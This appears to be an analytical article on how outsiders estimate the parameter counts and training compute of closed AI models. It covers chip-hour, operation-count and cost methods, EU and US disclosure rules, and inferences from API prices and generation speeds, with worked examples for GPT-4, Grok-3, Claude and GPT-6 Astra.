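In an April 2025 Bluesky thread, Kellogg (2025) announced that a Microsoft medical paper listed the "previously unknown model sizes" of several closed models. The post gave GPT-4 as 1.76 trillion parameters, GPT-4o as 200 billion, GPT-4o-mini as 8 billion, o1-mini as 100 billion, o1-preview as 300 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as about 175 billion. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so readers could easily believe that its researchers had accidentally revealed real figures.

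*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft's health division and the University of Washington, introduced a set of 3,848 clinical texts for testing whether models can find and correct medical errors. The researchers marked the sizes of the closed models with an approximation sign and explained that they had taken these estimates only from public articles. They wrote that they "cannot vouch for their accuracy" and had included the numbers to give context for the test results. This warning was already in the version dated 3 January 2025, three months before Kellogg's post, which kept the approximation sign for Claude but dropped it for every OpenAI model.

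The paper uses the sizes mainly to group models in its table of results. It has no size for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet the table puts that model in the group with roughly 100 to 300 billion parameters.

The MEDEC paper's footnote on sources lists five web pages, the first of which is Thompson's page on o1. Thompson's *Models Table* also lists the MEDEC paper among its references, under Microsoft's name. Thompson seems to cite it, reasonably, as an example of research that uses the tracker. But this circular citation could mislead someone checking the size of GPT-4, who could find 1.76 trillion in both the tracker and a Microsoft paper and conclude that two sources agree, although neither has added any evidence.

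Thompson italicizes estimates but puts figures quoted from papers in the same ordinary type as a lab's own disclosures, which makes such a mistake easier to make. Anyone who applied this rule to MEDEC without checking its sources would present its borrowed guesses as if they were reliable figures. A tracker needs to record where the paper got the number as well as the paper's title.

A reader who mistook MEDEC's estimates for a leak from Microsoft would also have had no reason to take conflicting estimates seriously. Erdil's guess for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, published the same month as the first version of MEDEC, was around 400 billion parameters, more than twice MEDEC's 175 billion.

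Writers sometimes cite a figure for the wrong model. Thompson cites 200 billion parameters as an outside check on o1's size, but that was Erdil's figure for GPT-4o, so it can't confirm anything about o1.

### Musk's figures for Claude

In April 2026, Musk said that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet has 1 trillion parameters and the larger Claude Opus has 5 trillion. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models. Musk runs a competitor, xAI, so he has inside knowledge of its Grok models but not of Claude.

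Musk may still have inside information, since engineers move between AI companies and some may take confidential details with them. xAI also runs large models, so its staff can judge better than most people what Claude's prices and speeds imply. Or Musk may have repeated an estimate already in circulation. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone which of these happened.

Musk's figure for Opus matches the 5 trillion that Thompson gives for Claude Opus 4.6. The two estimates may not be independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Thompson relies partly on rumours and public comments by executives, and Musk could have seen Thompson's table. Rounding to the nearest trillion also makes a match less surprising.

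Sonnet and Opus are names for whole series of models, so a figure for "Opus" doesn't establish the size of any particular version. The figure also needs to specify total or active parameters. A competitor may have a reason to exaggerate, since a smaller model looks more impressive if the model it nearly matches is huge. Trackers can reasonably record Musk's numbers as low-confidence claims by a rival, but shouldn't treat them as disclosures just because he stated them publicly.

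### What the law requires

Regulators can demand figures that companies won't volunteer, and the European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that could pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation of a model's architecture, parameters, training time and training compute, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Some open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

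The Commission's 2025 guidelines also settle much of what counts as training compute. Under them, developers should count post-training as well as pretraining, and generally include the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. That is far more precise than most outside estimates, so the leading companies should already have a usable number based on a common definition.

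The public doesn't see this information. Officials must protect trade secrets, and the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish need not include their compute. Businesses that build products on a model are entitled to somewhat more, including its number of parameters, again subject to trade secrecy. But the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice lets a developer give them a size band instead of an exact number, and the top band is "more than 1 trillion" parameters. If Musk is right about Claude Opus, it is five times as large as that band's lower limit.

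Outsiders therefore have to work out which models cross the EU's compute threshold. Epoch AI's list includes Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate labelled as low-precision. Epoch inferred the number from benchmark scores and noted that the model's compute was similar to GPT-4's, which OpenAI has never disclosed. If the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.6, Claude 3 Opus is only at the threshold.

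American state laws require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Although the law's threshold is based on compute, companies don't have to report how much they used to the state or the public.

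New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also focuses on safety plans and incidents, not on disclosing compute.

A safety report can show that a developer believes its model is above a threshold only if the report was filed under one of these laws, and companies also publish such reports voluntarily. For the newest models, the thresholds are too low to help much in estimating compute. Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 94 times the EU threshold and more than nine times the American one. The model would still be above both if OpenAI had used three times as much compute as estimated, or a third as much.

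## Computing training compute from chips and architecture

Epoch AI records how it got each compute figure in its database. According to Our World in Data, either the developer reported the figure or Epoch derived it from an operation count, hardware, cost or benchmark scores. The cost method converts dollars into chip time, then follows the hardware method.

### Chips, time and speed

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

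training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, according to its manufacturer. Chips fall well short of it in training because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilization, the share of peak speed that chips reach, at 30 to 50 percent for large training runs.

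Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI wrote that it had trained the largest version for roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. This gives the first two numbers in the formula as a single product. A V100 can do up to 125 trillion operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With an assumed utilization of 30 percent:

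2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the chip-days. The peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Epoch assumed a 16-bit format because a major company had trained the model in 2020. In the older 32-bit format, a V100 peaks at about 16 trillion operations per second, so the estimate would be about an eighth as large.

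Even a developer's own utilization figure can be misread, because utilization has two definitions. DataHub's *All AI Models*, which describes the fields in Epoch's database, lists a separate field for each. Model FLOP utilization counts only the operations that the model's design requires. Hardware FLOP utilization also counts repeated work. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations to the usual six per parameter per token, so hardware utilization can be a third higher than model utilization for the same run.

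### Counting the operations

Epoch prefers to count operations when the architecture and the amount of training data are known, because this method needs no assumption about utilization. The calculation adds up the operations each layer performs in a forward pass, triples the total to include the backward pass, and multiplies by the number of training examples, including repeats. A layer that connects every one of N inputs to every one of M outputs takes 2 × N × M operations. For most language models, the calculation reduces to the rule of six.

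The rule doesn't work for many image models. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at many positions in an image, reusing its parameters each time. A filter with nine parameters, applied at 10,000 positions, takes 180,000 operations in a forward pass, or 20,000 per parameter instead of two. Someone estimating the compute for such a model has to calculate it layer by layer.

Epoch shows the full method on the model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The model has six pairs of encoder and decoder layers, and each pair has three attention blocks and two fully connected blocks. Epoch counts 2.6 million operations per token for an attention block and 17 million for a fully connected one. The six pairs therefore take about 250 million, and a final layer that scores 30,000 possible words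 takes another 61 million. Google trained the model for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all:

3 × (3.1 × 10⁸) × (7.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This example seems to contain a mistake. Epoch gives each attention head an input of 64 numbers, but in Google's design each head reads all 1,024 numbers that represent the token. Correcting this raises the count for an attention block to 8.5 million and the total to about 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a third higher. The mistake is easy to miss because Epoch's parameter count for the same model is still close to the published 213 million. That calculation repeats the error but also counts three word tables where Google used one shared table, and the two errors roughly cancel.

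An error of a third is still small by the standards of these databases, and the two methods can agree more closely, as they do for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used roughly 31 million H100-hours to train it, according to R&D World. The H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 30 to 50 percent utilization, the hardware method gives 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule of six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, equivalent to 34 percent utilization. This agreement is better evidence than the match with Meta's own compute figure because the two methods use different inputs, chip-hours for the first and parameters and tokens for the second.

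### GPT-4, Grok-3 and GPT-6 Astra

Such a check is rarely possible for closed models. For GPT-4, Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the training hardware and duration, neither of which OpenAI has confirmed. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives the figures from the SemiAnalysis leak as around 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, that many chips would perform 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. Epoch's estimate therefore corresponds to a utilization of 33 percent.

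Assuming 90 to 100 days of training and the usual range of utilization, the total is 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the leak is right, Epoch's estimate is probably within a factor of 1.6 of the true value. Any error in the number of chips would throw the estimate off by the same factor.

More of the inputs for Grok-3 are public, mostly because Musk has talked about them. Tom's Hardware reported his statement that pretraining took ten times as much compute as Grok 2, and gave the number of chips as 100,000 H100s. R&D World gives a total of about 200 million GPU-hours, or 83 days on 100,000 chips. The number format and utilization are unknown.

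At 16-bit peak speed, 200 million H100-hours come to 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so Epoch's figure of 4.6 × 10²⁶ would need a utilization of 65 percent. A more normal 40 percent gives 2.8 × 10²⁶. Musk's comparison gives a similar 3.0 × 10²⁶, which is ten times Epoch's estimate for Grok 2.

At least two assumptions would produce the higher figure. One is that Grok-3 was trained in an 8-bit format, which doubles an H100's peak speed, so a utilization of 32 percent would be enough. The other is that Grok-3 used 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, which gives 4.5 × 10²⁶. Musk mentioned a factor of 15, but R&D World reports it as a comparison between xAI's supercomputers, not the two models. The estimates still differ by only a factor of 1.6, so Epoch's "high-precision" label for Grok-3 is defensible.

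Any error in the Grok-3 figures also carries over to Grok-4. Epoch AI estimated Grok-4's training at 246 million H100-hours by starting from Grok-3 and making an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. Epoch AI also warned that xAI's public statements are often vague.

The hardware is the only known input for GPT-6 Astra. The 100,000 or more Grace Blackwell chips were at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman declined to discuss the architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, so outsiders can't count the operations. OpenAI also hasn't published how long the training run lasted, the number format or the chip utilization.

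Our World in Data gives Epoch's estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP without a derivation, but readers can work backward from it. A Blackwell chip of this type has a 16-bit peak of about 2,500 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 of them would do 10²⁰ operations per second and reach the estimate in 109 days, which is a plausible length for a training run.

Other plausible assumptions give quite different estimates. The dates on Thompson's *GPT-6* page imply about six months of pretraining. At the same rate, that would give 1.6 × 10²⁷, and using 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would double it to 3.1 × 10²⁷. A 90-day run in 16-bit at 30 percent utilization would give 5.8 × 10²⁶. Epoch's estimate is toward the lower end of this range, and OpenAI could have used three times as much compute without contradicting its public statements.

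### From dollars to operations

Executives sometimes talk about what a model cost when they won't discuss its size. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "cost a few $10M's to train" and declined to give an exact number. Dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest is the hardware formula. Suppose the cost was $30 million and an H100 cost $2 an hour. Anthropic would then have paid for 15 million H100-hours. At 40 percent of the 16-bit peak:

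15,000,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The cost is vague, and every other input, including the type of chip, is an assumption. The table changes one assumption at a time. Its low and high prices are the ones Epoch AI used to estimate the cost of GPT-4.5.

| Assumption changed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Cost of $20 million | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Cost of $50 million | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
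| $3 per chip-hour | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| $1.50 per chip-hour | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 percent utilization | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 50 percent utilization | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit format | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |

Changing any one assumption moves the answer by no more than about a factor of 2. If all the assumptions were wrong in the same direction, the answer could be as low as 7 × 10²⁴ or as high as 1.2 × 10²⁶, a factor of 17 apart. That is unlikely, but the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ lies within this range, so we can't tell from Amodei's remark alone whether the model crossed it.

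Epoch has used this method for several models. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also cost a few tens of millions of dollars, from which Epoch derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. It recorded 3.4 × 10²⁵, close to the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. For Mistral Large, Epoch combined the known cost with the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway and got 1.1 × 10²⁵. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it instead used benchmark scores and got 3.6 × 10²⁵, which matches a cost of $50 million in the table.

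The word "cost" can also mean different things. DeepSeek calculated the widely quoted $6 million for its DeepSeek-V3 model by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Converting that figure back into compute at the same rate only recovers the chip-hours. Amodei accepted DeepSeek's number for the single model but stressed that the company's total spending, including research, was far higher.

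Whether a company owns or rents its chips may make little difference to the estimated cost. Epoch estimated Grok-4's cost from rental prices and again from electricity and hardware depreciation, and got $490 million both times. Both estimates use the same 246 million H100-hours, so their agreement supports the price per hour but not the number of hours.

### Which assumptions matter most

When no utilization figure is published, anyone estimating compute from hardware has to assume one, but this assumption is usually the smallest source of error. If they assume 40 percent and the true figure is 30 or 50 percent, the estimate is off by a factor of about 1.3 at most.

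Number format matters more, because going from 16-bit to 8-bit doubles an H100's peak speed. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high as these for calculations that skip zeros, but skipping zeros is little use in ordinary training. Epoch counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so choosing the wrong peak speed throws off the estimate by the same factor.

Compute estimates can be wrong even when the number format is known, because developers may not get the full speedup from a faster format. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed. By the rule of six, V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Applying 40 percent utilization to the 8-bit peak gives 8.0 × 10²⁴, which is too high by a factor of 2.4. Using the 16-bit peak gives 4.0 × 10²⁴, which is much closer even though the training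 was largely in 8-bit.

Post-training is harder to rank because its share of compute has changed so much. In its study of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch assumed that training the company's early reasoning models took 1 to 30 percent as much compute as training the models they started from. Leaving that out would make an estimate too low by at most a factor of 1.3. If a developer now uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, leaving out reinforcement learning halves the estimate.

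The databases also aren't entirely clear about what their training compute figures include. Our World in Data defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, while Epoch records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, according to its documentation. DataHub lists another column for post-training.

Failed runs and experiments can use far more compute than the final training run. Epoch AI counts only the final run, so this other compute causes errors mainly when someone starts from a company's total spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. The middle of Epoch's ranges for GPT-4.5 implies that its final run cost about $400 million. Treating the $5 billion as the cost of GPT-4.5 would overstate the model's training compute by a factor of about 13.

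In practice, the most serious problem is probably counting chips that a company had but didn't use for the run. xAI's supercomputer, Colossus, eventually had 200,000 chips, but Tom's Hardware described the expansion to that number as still to come when Musk announced that Grok-3's pretraining was complete. Assuming that Grok-3 used all 200,000 would double the compute estimate.

The gap is wider for OpenAI. Epoch AI converts the company's disclosed power capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The 100,000 Blackwell chips in Astra's run were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, so using the company-wide total would overestimate the run's compute by a factor of about 7. Uncertainty about training time can also cause errors. Epoch AI gives "months" of training as an example of a disclosure that fits a wide range of values, and a six-month run would use three times as much compute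 as a two-month run on the same chips.

### What chip supply rules out

A company's total number of chips is a poor guide to how much compute a particular run used, but it limits how much the run could have used. In Transformer's article, written when the H100 was the standard chip, Josh You of Epoch AI used this limit to explain why OpenAI hadn't trained a much larger model. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. The run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

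The same reasoning narrows the range for GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had devoted the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s entirely to training it for six months, at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit format, the run would have reached about 10²⁸ FLOP. A Speculative label would allow nearly three times as much, up to 2.9 × 10²⁸. OpenAI may have added chips during the run, and an 8-bit format would raise the limit, but the company also needed chips to serve about a billion users. A forecaster can therefore reasonably exclude the top of the Speculative range as very unlikely.

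The maximum possible compute is lower for training runs that use only one data centre. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, compared the monthly capacity of the largest site in December 2025 with Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Twenty such runs use 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so that site could have reached Astra's estimated compute in a little over two months. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have capacity for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, or about five runs the size of Astra's. If capacity grows at that rate, the upper limit will soon be too high to rule out much.

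Supply figures are more useful for Anthropic, whose newest models often have no compute estimate. Epoch AI describes a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s. Running it for three months at 40 percent utilization would give about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Astra. Anthropic's absence from the top of Epoch's chart therefore needn't reflect a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a tool, launched in September 2026, that estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

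Evidence about the site and dates of a training run can turn an upper limit into an estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate. It put the length of the run at 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, these ranges give 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's list of large models gives only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, about half the bottom of that range. The lower figure was apparently inferred from benchmark scores.

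## Inferring size from price and speed

Chip arithmetic requires some information about the training run, but once a model is on sale, anyone can look up its price and measure how fast it generates text. Both depend partly on size, because a larger model uses more chip time per token.

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read all the active parameters from memory. The speed of that memory limits how fast one user can receive text. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each, and runs on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each chip can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so the limit is:

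(8 × 4.8 × 10¹²) ÷ (1 × 10¹¹) = 384 tokens per second

With 200 billion active parameters, the limit would be 192 tokens a second. The same calculation also gives a maximum size from a measured speed. A model that generates 100 tokens a second on this hardware can have at most 384 billion active parameters at one byte each.

Real speeds are lower. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) assumes that chips sustain about 75 percent of their advertised memory speed, which cuts the limit to 288 tokens a second. The chips also have to exchange results about four times in each layer. If a model has 100 layers and each exchange takes 10 microseconds, this adds 4 milliseconds per token to the 3.5 spent reading from memory, and the speed drops to about 130 tokens a second.

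A company can spread a larger model over more chips to read its parameters faster, but the chips then take longer to exchange data. Erdil found that, on balance, a dense model's speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. From a baseline of 400 tokens a second for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this rule gives 135 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter one, in line with the fastest services on Nvidia chips at the time.

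Under this rule, size is inversely proportional to the square of speed, so a model that runs twice as fast should be a quarter of the size. A 1.5-fold error in the speed becomes a 2.25-fold error in the inferred size.

### Serving many users at once

The limit of 384 tokens a second applies to each user, not to the whole system. Once the chips have read a parameter, they can apply it to many users' tokens, a practice called batching. In the example, extra users barely slow anyone down until there are about 200 of them, when the eight chips start to take longer to do the calculations than to read the parameters.

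Serving more users at once greatly reduces the cost per token. At $3 per chip-hour, the eight chips cost $24 an hour. To cover that, a single user receiving 384 tokens a second would have to pay about $17 per million tokens, while 200 users of the same model, each receiving tokens at the same speed, would each have to pay about 9 cents per million.

This calculation overstates the saving because it ignores communication between chips and the length of users' conversations. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* reports that running an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters on H200s costs $1.09 per million tokens with about 25 simultaneous requests and $2.14 with about 7. Customers can't see how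 many requests share the chips.

Batching also makes cost depend on more than the active parameters. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so a large batch uses nearly all of them. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's router chose six of the 384 experts in each layer at random for every token, a batch of 200 tokens would use about 96 percent of them. The amount of arithmetic would still depend on the active parameters, but the hardware would have to read nearly all the parameters from memory.

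Chips can process all the input tokens in a prompt in parallel, so they spend most of their time on arithmetic and less of it waiting for memory than when they generate output. Erdil estimates that they reach at least 50 percent of peak speed on input but only about 17 percent on output, which should make input tokens about three times cheaper. The input price is also the better guide to active parameters, because processing input is mostly arithmetic.

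The cost of output tokens can depend as much on the length of the conversation as on the size of the model. To write each new token, the chips read the model's parameters and also stored data about every earlier token, which they must read separately for each user. For Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, this stored data amounts to 36 gigabytes per user at 100,000 tokens. With seven such users, the chips read more conversation data than parameters. On H100s at $2 an hour, reading the conversation data alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is a larger model but stores about a sixth as much data per token, so it can be cheaper to run on long documents.

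### Erdil's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Erdil based the December 2024 estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these prices and speeds:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to about 55 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | $10 | 100–150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |

GPT-4o was cheaper and faster than its predecessors, so it was probably smaller. If price were proportional to size, GPT-4o would be a sixth the size of GPT-4, or 300 billion parameters if the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion is right. But OpenAI's profit margin and chips could have changed between the two models.

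Erdil therefore used a serving-cost model developed at Epoch AI to calculate the cheapest way to serve GPT-4's leaked design, and scaled-down versions of it, at a given speed on H200s. The calculation assumed a cost of $3 per chip-hour, to represent what OpenAI could have earned by using the chip for something else. It showed that OpenAI would have needed a model much smaller than GPT-4 to comfortably serve more than 100 tokens a second. Allowing for some markup over the chip costs, Erdil estimated a size about an eighth of GPT-4's, or 225 billion parameters, and rounded it to 200 billion. Erdil said this estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2.

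This argument depends mainly on speed. In the 2025 paper, Erdil calculated that a company could serve the full-size GPT-4 at 61 tokens a second for $4.53 per million tokens, using 100 H100s at $2 an hour. GPT-4o's price of $10 per million was more than twice that cost, so the price alone doesn't show that GPT-4o was smaller. But the full-size GPT-4 could reach at most 106 tokens a second, and only by using 460 chips for a single user, so it couldn't have matched GPT-4o's 100 to 150 tokens a second at any reasonable price.

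The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker for the same reason. In 2024, Erdil thought a very efficient setup might just break even serving GPT-4 at Sonnet's price and speed. Anthropic probably charged well above cost, so Sonnet was probably much smaller than GPT-4. It also stayed fast on texts of 100,000 tokens. Erdil settled on around 400 billion parameters. But if GPT-4 cost $4.53 to serve at Sonnet's speed, as in the later paper, Anthropic could have charged $15 for a model the size of GPT-4 and kept a 70 percent margin.

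Both estimates also depend on the ratio of total to active parameters. In the leaked design, GPT-4's two active experts have about 222 billion parameters, so a version an eighth of the size would have about 28 billion active. A dense model with 200 billion parameters would need roughly seven times as much arithmetic per token as that smaller version. The estimate of 200 billion total parameters therefore assumes that GPT-4o is built like GPT-4. If OpenAI changed the design, GPT-4o could have the same price and speed with quite a different total.

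### Faster or cheaper without getting smaller

Companies can speed up a model without removing parameters. One way is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits so the chips have less to read. In Erdil's calculations for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, going from 16 bits to 4 raises the speed from 83 to 122 tokens a second and cuts the cost by two-thirds.

Another is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it reads a prompt. The large model then needs fewer passes through its parameters, and the way it accepts or rejects tokens keeps the quality of its output unchanged. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil calculates that this doubles the speed, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, at slightly higher cost. Someone who applied the square-root rule without knowing about speculative decoding would estimate the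 model at a quarter of its actual size.

A company can also charge more to run the same model faster. Anthropic offers some of its Claude Opus models in a fast mode, which its *Fast mode* documentation describes as the same model running up to 2.5 times faster. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens at normal speed, and $30 and $150 in fast mode. An outsider would conclude that the fast version was about six times smaller if they judged by speed, but six times larger if they judged by price.

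The clearest example of a price change is OpenAI's cut to the price of its reasoning model o3 on 10 June 2025, from $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens to $2 and $8. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), a post on the company's developer forum, attributed the cut to more efficient serving and described o3 as the "Same exact model—just cheaper." Some people suspected quantization, but Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, denied it in a comment quoted by Willison (2025), saying that the weights were the same and that OpenAI would have released a changed model under a new name.

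The price cut made o3 slightly cheaper than GPT-4o, which cost $2.50 and $10 (Willison, 2025). The day before, o3 had cost four times as much as GPT-4o. Anyone inferring size from price would have concluded that o3 was four times larger than GPT-4o one day and slightly smaller the next.

Lower costs may explain only part of the price cut. Google's Gemini had been much cheaper than o3 at similar performance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today*, so OpenAI may also have accepted a lower margin. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

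Speed can also change while the weights stay the same. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 40 percent faster. Sanders again said that the weights were unchanged, in a Hacker News discussion titled *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are now 40% faster*. The square-root rule would suggest that the model had lost half its parameters.

Companies usually don't explain price changes. In June 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4, three times what it later charged for Opus 4.6. The later model could be smaller, or Anthropic could have moved to better chips or accepted a lower margin.

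The choice of chips can affect cost more than any of this. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* compares the cost of running an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters on two Nvidia systems. A million tokens cost $4.85 on H200s and between 5 and 22 cents, depending on speed, on newer GB300 racks, a difference of 22 to 90 times. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than eight H200s can hold, and the H200 system handled only about one request at a time.

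### What hosts charge for open-weight models

Researchers can test the method on open-weight models, because their sizes are known and several companies sell access to the same model. *Observations about LLM inference pricing*, a post from the technical governance team at the research institute MIRI, compares prices from around the end of 2024. Each price is an average per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token.

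Within one company, a model's size predicts its price quite well. At Deep Infra, a relatively cheap host, size accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in price among dense models. But prices for the same model vary widely between companies. Hosts charged from $0.20 to $2.90 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and from $0.90 to $9.50 for the 405-billion version.

The post also fits a line to the lowest price for each model, which comes to 3 cents plus 2 cents for every 10 billion parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this line would give an estimate of about 85 billion parameters from the cheapest host's price and 1.4 trillion, which is 20 times too high, from the most expensive host's price.

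Applied to closed models, the line gives about 2 trillion parameters for GPT-4o and 2.8 trillion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are ten and seven times Erdil's estimates, respectively. *Observations about LLM inference pricing* treats these as maximum sizes, since OpenAI and Anthropic face less price competition and can charge far more than their costs. These maximums rest on the assumption that the cheapest hosts only break even. DeepSeek, one of the cheapest sellers of its own models, reported a theoretical profit of 545 percent over cost, so its full list prices would bring in more than six times what it spends on serving. If other cheap hosts have similar margins, the true maximums are higher.

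The data on mixture-of-experts models is limited, but it doesn't support a simple link between price and active parameters. Of the five such models that the post compares with dense ones, three cost about as much as a dense model between their active and total sizes, and the other two cost more than a dense model of their total size.

The serving model is more accurate when the size is known. Erdil compared an early version's calculations with speeds and prices from the host Fireworks, which served the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 400 tokens a second for 20 cents per million tokens, and the 70-billion version at about 150 tokens a second for 90 cents. The speeds were within a factor of 2 of the calculated maximum, and the prices were less than twice the calculated chip costs. But Erdil knew the models' sizes and designs, and competition kept the host's margin low, whereas all three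 are unknown for a closed model.

### Estimates from serving costs in 2026

Thompson treats price as one input among many because some companies charge close to cost and others add a large profit. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, relies more on serving costs but starts with the hardware. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) asks how large a model companies could serve at an acceptable speed on the chips available each year.

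Nesov bases the 2026 calculation on Nvidia's GB300 racks. He aims for 80 tokens a second and assumes that speculative decoding produces three tokens per pass, so each pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. A GB300 chip takes 36 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so a model that fills one rack just meets that limit. The rack has about 20 terabytes of memory, and if half of it holds users' conversations, the other half can hold 10 trillion parameters at one byte each. Nesov assumes that an eighth of them, about 1.3 trillion, are active.

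This shows how large a model a company could serve, but not whether any company has built one that large. Nesov argues that the largest models will probably be at least about this big, because extra total parameters add little cost until the memory runs out. That is plausible for a company with enough chips and training compute, but it can't establish the size of a particular model.

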